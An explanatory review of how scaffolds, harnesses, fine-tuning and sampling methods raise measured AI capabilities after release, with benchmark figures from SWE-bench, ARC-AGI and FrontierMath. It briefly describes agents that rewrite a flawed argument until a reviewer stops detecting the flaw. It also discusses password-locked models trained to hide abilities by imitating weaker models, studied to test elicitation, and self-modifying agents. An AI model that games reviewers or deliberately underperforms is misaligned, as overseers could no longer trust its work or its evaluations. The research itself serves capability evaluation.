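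Reviewers also create problems. An agent that cannot repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw, which can make the flaw hard for people to spot too. In other cases the agents never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each round.

A stopping rule ends such cycles but may also end useful work. Land's system made eight attempts at each grid and stopped there if these largely agreed. It stopped early on 37 of the 167 grids in his public evaluation and got 36 of them right. On the other one, the models assumed that a legend matching symbols to colours worked as it had in the examples, but it was inverted. Land doubts that further attempts would have helped, since every model made this assumption.

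### How far scaffolds moved scores on SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs, gave early evidence of how much the scaffold matters. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent on the easier Lite version with an early scaffold that used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant text and puts it in the prompt. With a later scaffold called CodeR, it scored 28.3 percent. This improvement came after GPT-4's release in March 2023, since SWE-bench did not exist until later. OpenAI concluded that risk assessments have to consider what outside developers might add to a model, and that testing should continue after training ends.

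Scores also changed with the choice of tasks, even when the model and scaffold stayed the same. With the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tested, GPT-4o scored 16 percent on the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that left out those with vague descriptions or with tests that could reject correct fixes.

Epoch AI judges that results on SWE-bench Verified depend as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw abilities. The scaffold can be simple, though. In July 2025, the SWE-bench website reported that mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines of Python, had scored 65 percent. The site now has a separate comparison that runs every model in this same minimal loop with only a shell, so that differences between scores reflect the models. Newer models may need less help with such tasks, and METR's scaffold experiments also bear on this possibility.

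OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 wrote out the original fix for the Django bug above when given the task's identifier and a fragment of the bug report. Such memorization complicates comparisons of scaffolds as well as models, because a better scaffold might raise the score partly by helping the model apply a fix it remembers.

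### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A much newer comparison uses the same model and test with two different harnesses. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores are for the semi-private games, which the public cannot see.

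Between moves, the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

Each headline figure is the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort, and the two figures come from different levels. The table shows all twelve runs and their costs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
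|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

Two evaluators could therefore have tested the same weights at the same low effort level and reported scores of 17.5 and 98.0 percent. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level. For the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens. Overall, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast.

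ARC Prize uses the Standard score for like-for-like comparisons because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. Scores with the adapter instead measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

The adapter adds no knowledge of the games, so its result shows that Astra's weights support very strong play. On 96 percent of levels, Astra with the adapter at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human who completed the level. It is less clear which of the adapter's two features helped, because ARC Prize's results do not separate them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. If that setting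 produces little hidden reasoning, the adapter has little to preserve, and most of the gain there presumably came from a better record of the game.

The Standard score still measures a real weakness. The harness gave Astra everything it needed to solve the games, and Astra could play them in the adapter runs, so it presumably failed to write down what it would need later. This weakness could matter wherever an agent has to continue from its own notes.

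Astra's 99.9 percent also doesn't measure its lead over other models. Many reports, including TNW's, compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. Other models may gain just as much from a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16 percent on the leaderboard. The company's claim about its own product needs an independent check.

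Neither Astra score is a gain after release, because OpenAI's memory features were available from the start.

### Systems built around existing models

Preserving a model's memory is a fairly light intervention. Some developers build much larger systems that make many calls to models they did not train.

Land's system makes up to 29 separate attempts at each ARC-AGI-2 grid, 21 of them with GPT-5.2, seven with Gemini 3 and one with Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model gets the puzzle as text and in others as a picture, and in some it has to write a program that produces the answer. Three more calls to GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each judge reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and picks a first choice, worth two points, and a second, worth one. The benchmark allows two guesses, so the system submits the two grids with the most points.

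In ARC Prize's official test, Land's system scored 72.9 percent at a cost of $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 alone, at its extra-high reasoning setting, scored 52.9 percent for $1.90, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent for $15.72. (Land's abstract also lists Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model at 54.0 percent, but his table attributes that score to a refinement system by the developer Poetiq.) Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 at about 20 times the cost, though failed requests and retries probably inflated his costs. The score comes from a single run, and the privacy settings for the official test prevented the models from running their code as they wrote it.

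His public evaluation, on which the system scored 76.1 percent, shows more clearly where the gain came from. At least one attempt was correct on 144 of the 167 grids, and the system solved 128. The judges solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have, and one more by combining parts of several wrong answers. A vote alone would therefore have solved about 120, or 72 percent, so most of the improvement over a single model seems to come from the number and variety of attempts. The judges helped most when the majority was wrong. On one grid, they chose the only correct attempt even though twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another.

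Variety mattered because the same puzzle can be easy in one form and nearly impossible in another. One puzzle requires enlarging a small region, as a magnifying glass would. Seven of the ten attempts that used a picture solved it, compared with one of the eight that used text and none of the eleven that wrote programs. Only programs solved another puzzle, which requires tracing the edges of shapes. Of the 130 grids that received all 29 attempts, 24 were solved by at least one picture or program attempt but by no text attempt. This is partly because only eight attempts used text, but an evaluator who presented the puzzles only as text would have underestimated these models.

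Google's AI co-mathematician spends much longer on each problem. A coordinating agent divides the work into parallel streams, and each stream has its own coordinator that can call other agents to write code, search the literature or attempt a proof. All the agents share a file system that keeps a record of failed approaches. They run on standard Gemini models without special training.

Epoch AI tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4 and entered the problems itself so that the developers could not see them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly relies on, had scored 19 percent. It solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that others had solved.

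Zheng and colleagues attribute the 29-point difference to the parallel streams, compulsory reviews and tools, but acknowledge that the conditions were unequal. Epoch AI's usual harness provides a Python interpreter and limits tokens, whereas the co-mathematician had no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. Some of its agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system than Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself. The difference therefore reflects both better organization and more computation, in unknown proportions.

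Single problems show more clearly what the scaffold contributed. On a tiling problem from Google's own test set, the co-mathematician translated the question into a large logic puzzle and gave it to an existing solver program. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think could also run code on this test, but they tried to solve the problem by theory alone, which was much harder. The solver did the final search, but the model had to come up with the idea of translating the problem and work out several difficult adaptations. A persistent file system and repeated testing made this work practical.

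In ordinary use, the co-mathematician also relies on its user. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it to settle an open question in group theory. A reviewer agent found a gap in the system's proof, Lackenby saw how to fill it, and the system then wrote up the complete argument. Because Lackenby supplied the missing step, the result is weak evidence of what the model could do in any scaffold without human help.

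### Scaffolds that models write themselves

AI systems helped Land design and code his solver, but he directed the work and chose what to keep. Zhang and colleagues automated much of that process with the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark instead.

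The search begins with the two-tool agent described above and builds an archive of agents. In each of 80 rounds, it selects a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent first attempts ten tasks, then more if it does well. It enters the archive as long as its code runs and it can still edit software. Agents with low scores can still become parents, because a feature with no immediate benefit may help a later version.

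Coding agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, raised their score on SWE-bench Verified from 20 to 50 percent by modifying their own code while the model's weights stayed fixed. They added better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts and a form of peer review. Two control experiments produced smaller gains. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so agents that had become better at coding could not use that skill to make further improvements. In the other, there was no archive of earlier agents, so each new agent had to build on the latest version.

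On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the scaffold changes for agents that ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues report that the discovered features also carry over to other models and benchmarks. Such tests matter because the search selects agents by their scores on the same benchmark that measures the final gain, so some overfitting is likely. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a successor that limits its Polyglot search to ten tasks, leaving most of the benchmark for testing.

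In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains on Polyglot with a later system. They observe that the earlier method analyses one failure at a time and leaves most of the archive unused. Their system can also compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, to find a recurring weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If one agent succeeded, the other tries to adapt the useful behaviour to its own code.

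To choose which agent to modify, the system uses a rule from earlier work by Wang and colleagues that takes an agent's descendants into account. For each agent $a$, it draws a random number from a Beta distribution:

$$\pi_a^C \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C(a)),\ \kappa(1+n_f^C(a))\big)$$

Here $n_s^C(a)$ and $n_f^C(a)$ are the numbers of successful and failed task attempts by the agent and all its descendants (its family), and $\kappa$ controls how widely the draws vary. The family with the highest draw is selected. With $\kappa = 1$, draws for a family with 30 successes and 10 failures are usually near 0.74. Draws for a family with one success and one failure average 0.5, but they vary so widely that the family is sometimes selected and gets another chance.

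Liu and colleagues also explain mathematically why comparisons should help. Suppose a task needs five parts of the scaffold and one is broken. If the agent knows only that the task failed, it has a one-in-five chance of picking the right part to repair. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and the same broken part caused both failures, the chance rises to one in two. Their simulations assume this advantage, so evidence for it in practice has to come from the benchmarks.

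On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. Liu and colleagues note that this exceeds GPT-5's score, but they took that score from a public leaderboard, where GPT-5 ran without the heavily optimized scaffold. The rise from 50.8 percent is better evidence of the scaffold's effect, because the model's weights did not change.

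The researchers then moved the scaffold to DeepSeek-V4-Pro without evolving it again, and the combination scored 96.9 percent. A scaffold that one model wrote can evidently work well with another. How much the scaffold adds depends on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in a plain scaffold, which may already be high because the model is strong. Even so, transfer makes these gains easy to spread, because one group can run a long search and others can use the resulting code with any suitable model.

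A model can also build part of its own scaffold during a task, as ARC Prize observed when GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver. The harness, PRO-LONG, gave Astra a sandbox for running code, and Astra wrote new tools for each game. Because the maze had guards, Astra then wrote programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another that compared predictions with what happened in the game. It wrote these tools without a long evolutionary search.

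In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, an ability that needs a better scaffold is reachable if the system can write and run that scaffold without an outside developer. The system still needs permission to run code, enough computation and some way to tell whether a change has helped. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people supplied the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents, and the agents could not alter those rules. Astra needed only the sandbox, because it could check its predictions against the game.

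## How fine-tuning after release uncovers or adds abilities

Unlike prompts, extra computation and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It is still thought to uncover existing abilities in some cases, because some changes are too small to contain the ability. If adjusting a hundred of a model's billions of weights makes it much better at algebra, the ability must have been mostly in the other weights already, and the adjustment only brought it into use.

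### What goes in and what changes

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers. The training program gives the model a prompt and the start of the answer, checks how much probability the model assigns to the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Over a whole answer, it reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

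where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the weights. People can write the answers, or a stronger model can, in which case researchers call the method distillation.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Many people therefore train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

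$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Higher ranks allow more complicated changes. The finished adapter is a small file that people can share and add to their own copies of the model.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs problems and a program that checks answers, but no worked solutions. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

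$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

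### Who can fine-tune a released model

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, using any method and any data. For example, the company DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a public model from its competitor Alibaba, on long solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1 model.

If a model's weights are private, outsiders depend on the provider to fine-tune it. Typically, customers upload examples, and the provider trains a separate version of the model, runs it on its own servers and gives customers the outputs but not the weights. The provider decides which models and methods to offer, and it can inspect the data or withdraw the fine-tuned model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a developer can rerun its evaluations as post-training methods advance, and respond to dangerous improvements, as long as the model remains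 secure on its servers. A developer that has published the weights can also rerun the evaluations, but it cannot recall the copies.

### Little data and few weights

Many practitioners assume that fine-tuning mostly uncovers abilities a model already has. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, written around the time of Claude 3.7, compares a base model to a Formula 1 car, which a team improves greatly over a season without replacing the chassis or engine. The author's team raised the average score of the public model OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the original training unchanged. As evidence against this view, the essay mentions a mathematics data set with as many as 14.3 million examples, on which scores kept improving, though most of the gain came early. It also acknowledges that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but says it is hard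 to know when a skill is new.

By one criterion, an ability was latent if training on very little data, or changing very few weights, brings it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures this by training a limited number of randomly chosen parameters and comparing the result with full fine-tuning. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters could close up to 50 percent of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. The share of the gap closed followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes.

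The smaller parameter counts are striking because a hundred parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 400 bytes, or about three sentences of text, which is far too little for a course in mathematics. Ten thousand parameters could hold 40,000 bytes, the length of a long magazine article, so that count alone is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability. However, Donoway and colleagues note that trained parameters rarely come close to this limit.

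*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 written solutions from DeepSeek's R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, even though their predictions on held-out data improved. A rank-1 adapter, with 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters, also produced large gains in the 32-billion-weight model. Since the same data did not help the smaller models, the solutions can't have supplied the whole ability. But the larger model may simply learn faster from examples, rather than having had the ability beforehand.

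A better test is to teach a model the relevant skill and see how this affects later training. Donoway and colleagues preview such an experiment, using their measure of how much usable information training writes into the weights. A model that had first been taught a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to several model families and kinds of task, and likewise reports that uncovering an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock much of a model's best performance.

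A single example can have a large effect because it can indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues observe that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?" The model can already produce all three, and one sample answer shows which kind the user wants. When training uncovers an ability, the information gained per example should therefore fall steadily as the data set grows. But it may rise at first when training teaches an ability with several components, because the model cannot generalize until it has been trained on most of them.

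### Where the criterion misleads

Some of the apparent gains from fine-tuning come only from learning the right format. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models often make formatting errors, and that the length and quality of the examples in the prompt can change their scores substantially. If the starting score came from a weak prompt, a tiny fine-tuning change may raise the score a lot, but a better prompt would have done the same. For this reason, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer when measuring how much a model has learned.

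The number of parameters needed also varies with the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a small image classifier needed more trainable dimensions to learn 100 image categories than to learn 10, though the network was almost the same size. So no single parameter count could separate uncovering an ability from teaching it on every task. The published counts are upper bounds, because they come from randomly chosen parameters and a better choice might need fewer, so a high count is poor evidence that an ability was absent before fine-tuning.

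A small amount of fine-tuning data can also add new knowledge. For example, a few examples could teach a model the four-digit code for a particular door, which takes about 13 bits, even though the model didn't already know the code. When a little information is enough to produce an ability, it shows only that whatever the model lacked was small. To conclude that the ability was latent, one also needs to argue that the whole ability is too large to fit into so little information, which is plausible for algebra but false for the door code.

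### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers can check such a criterion on models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned them without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. The main experiments used public models with about 7 billion weights and tested programming, competition mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

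On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

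When many of the demonstrations were wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, fine-tuning left performance below its full level however many examples the researchers added. This is a serious problem for eliciting abilities that exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations.

When there were no good demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the programming tasks, provided that the model's visible attempts were sometimes right. The results were much worse on mathematics, where the model had learned to imitate a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward.

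Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons why naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than those locked behind a password. The password gives the model a simple rule for when to perform well, whereas a natural failure could depend on the context in more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the strong behaviour just before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy version, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it during fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* used models that were harder to unlock, and on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability.

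The MMLU result counts against any strict version of the small-data criterion. The model could answer the questions when given the password, but fine-tuning it to answer without the password took hundreds of examples. Someone who didn't know about the password and stopped after ten examples would have thought the model lacked the knowledge.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers produced the first reasoning models with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and researchers disagree about what this training does. Sceptics think it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already produce, while others think the model discovers ways of reasoning that were out of its reach.

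In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. If it does, the trained model should solve problems that its base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets. They compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with versions trained with reinforcement learning, measuring coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Most of the trained versions came from other groups working with public weights, so this training took place after the base models' release.

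The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

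Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its expected single-attempt score is 5 percent, but with 128 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training makes success certain on six problems and impossible on the other four, the single-attempt score rises to 60 percent and coverage falls to 60 percent. Yue and colleagues saw such a shift in their data, with more problems near 100 percent success after training but also more at zero.

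High coverage in mathematics can come from lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23 percent of the problems. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME 2024, it did so for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. The same crossover appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by chance is almost impossible.

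By contrast, DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen model had much higher coverage than its base model across the whole range of attempts, which suggests that R1's solutions added something the base model lacked. The result also shows that the coverage test can detect an expansion of abilities when there is one.

Coverage with 256 attempts only approximates what the weights support. A problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts will normally look unsolvable in 256, and if training raises that chance to one in two, the ability will look new. Reinforcement learning can also make a large practical difference even if it adds no new abilities in Yue and colleagues' sense, because a solution that turns up once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check the answers. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model. Raising the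 number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

### Getting the same gains without training

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on solutions the base model already favours, sampling from the base model differently should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A model assigns a probability $p(\mathbf{x})$ to every complete answer $\mathbf{x}$. They sampled answers in proportion to $p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 4$, which makes probable answers much more probable relative to the rest.

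Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, a standard setting that applies the same exponent to one token at a time. Suppose that opening A leads to a single complete answer with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ and B a weight of $0.6^4$, so the model chooses A about 16 percent of the time. Karan and Du's method gives B a weight of $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$ instead, so the model chooses A about 61 percent of the time. The method therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable answer over an opening that leads to many less probable ones.

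Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program approximates this distribution. It generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the model makes it compared with the old one, without ever checking whether the answer is correct. After ten rounds it moves on to the next block. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this took about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

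The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final answer per problem. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. The reinforcement learning used GRPO on mathematics problems only.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
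| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, sampling alone came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. Low temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for much of this. On MATH500, lowering the temperature gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 19 of the 29 points that reinforcement learning gained over ordinary sampling. The Phi results are weaker evidence in the dispute because that model's reinforcement learning run failed, barely improving its mathematics and making its programming worse.

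These experiments are good evidence that the Qwen models already had most of the abilities this training brought out. They don't show what longer training does to a larger model, or what reinforcement learning adds when an agent learns from many rounds of interaction. Developers of commercial reasoning models also do much of this training before release, so outsiders probably gain less by repeating it.

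### Replies that report new abilities

Cai and colleagues cite studies with more optimistic conclusions. Some score the reasoning as well as the final answer and find that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning. Another reports that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

The proposed method is meant to fix groups of attempts in which every attempt fails. It samples the model 256 times on each training problem to measure how hard the problem is for that model. It then selects ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten more that it just fails to solve in 256. A stronger model writes structured solutions to these twenty, and the weaker model trains on them before ordinary reinforcement learning resumes on problems of suitable difficulty. The cycle runs three times.

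Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average coverage with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. The tests were MATH500 and two years of AIME problems, so guessing may have inflated the coverage of every model.

The improvement doesn't show that reinforcement learning discovers new abilities by itself, because the method also uses solutions from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can raise coverage. By the coverage test, the trained models gained abilities, since they solved problems that 256 earlier attempts had failed to solve. But each round used only twenty solutions, and by the small-data criterion, a few dozen demonstrations are more likely to have uncovered abilities than to have taught them. Both conclusions can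 be right, because ordinary sampling can miss an ability that a small change to the weights would make easy to use.

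## How large the gains are and where they stop

Prompting, extra computation, scaffolds and fine-tuning help with different tasks, so their effects are hard to compare. Ten more points on a mathematics test may reflect a bigger improvement than ten more points on a quiz. One way to compare them is by how much extra training would have produced the same improvement.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this amount the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model took an amount of computation $C$ to train and that an enhancement raises its score from $p$ to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the computation it would take to train a model that scores $p^*$ without the enhancement. Then

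$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much on this test as five times the training would have. The definition assumes developers trained both models efficiently. If they wasted much of the larger model's training, the enhancement will look better than it is.

One of their examples uses a 2021 experiment with GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each problem, then submitted the one rated highest by a second copy of the model, fine-tuned as a "verifier". This way, a model of between 6 and 7 billion weights did better than a 175-billion-weight model that had been fine-tuned on the same problems but gave a single answer. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger one took about 26 times as much computation to train. The compute-equivalent gain of verification was therefore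 more than 26, since matching the small model's score would have taken a model even larger than the 175-billion-weight one.

Training the verifier took about 150 million tokens (7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens per solution), or 0.05 percent of the original training. But the compute-equivalent gain leaves out the compute needed to answer questions. Writing and rating 100 solutions with the small model takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one. A single answer from the large model takes only about 26 times as much as one from the small model, if compute per token rises in proportion to the number of weights. Anyone with enough questions to answer would therefore have used less compute overall by training the large model.

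Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five types, and the table gives an example of each. "One-time cost" is a share of the original training computation, and "running cost" is a multiple of the usual cost per answer.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
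| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | The verifier described above | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better training data | A small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

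*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, reports that some enhancements improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1 percent of the cost. Others require more. For example, fine-tuning Google's PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers to produce Minerva took about 10 percent of the original training compute.

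### Where the measure breaks down

An enhancement's gain can vary widely between tasks. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on arithmetic but about 1, meaning no improvement, on translation, even though it had a translation tool. A method that lets a model look up similar text while it predicts the next word had a gain of 43 on one data set and almost none on another. The highest figure in the survey's summary table, over 3,900, is for the training that turned GPT-3 into an assistant. That figure is based on how often people preferred the model's replies, which is what the training optimized. The same training brought no improvement on many standard language tests.

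The models used for comparison matter just as much. Using PaLM, Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain of about 9 from chain-of-thought prompting on several tests. But the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which made more training look less effective than it was. When they repeated the calculation with data from newer Anthropic models, seven of the eight estimates fell between 1.2 and 2, partly because the tasks were less mathematical. The eighth estimate, 0.05, is meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one on that test. It would imply that the prompt was harmful, but the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by more than ten points.

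Some estimates extrapolate far beyond any model that existed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, with about ten times the training compute. The LATS scaffold scored 39 points higher than a simpler scaffold. If every 15 points costs a factor of ten, then 39 points cost

$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

This line is based on two data points. A similar calculation for Minerva with majority voting gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 million on the MATH benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible. When more training barely raises the score, even a modest improvement converts into an enormous compute-equivalent gain. When no language model can do the task on its own, such as running a chemistry experiment through a robot, the gain is undefined.

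How gains combine is an open question. If they multiplied, six enhancements with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 each would match more than a 15,000-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each addition brings less than the one before, but they had too little data to check. Google DeepMind added six techniques in sequence to AlphaCode, its system for programming contests, and raised the share of problems solved by a billion-weight model from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. Three of the six steps lowered the score slightly, and all six together had a compute-equivalent gain of about 6. This shows that many enhancements can add up to a fairly small gain, but not how two strong ones would combine.

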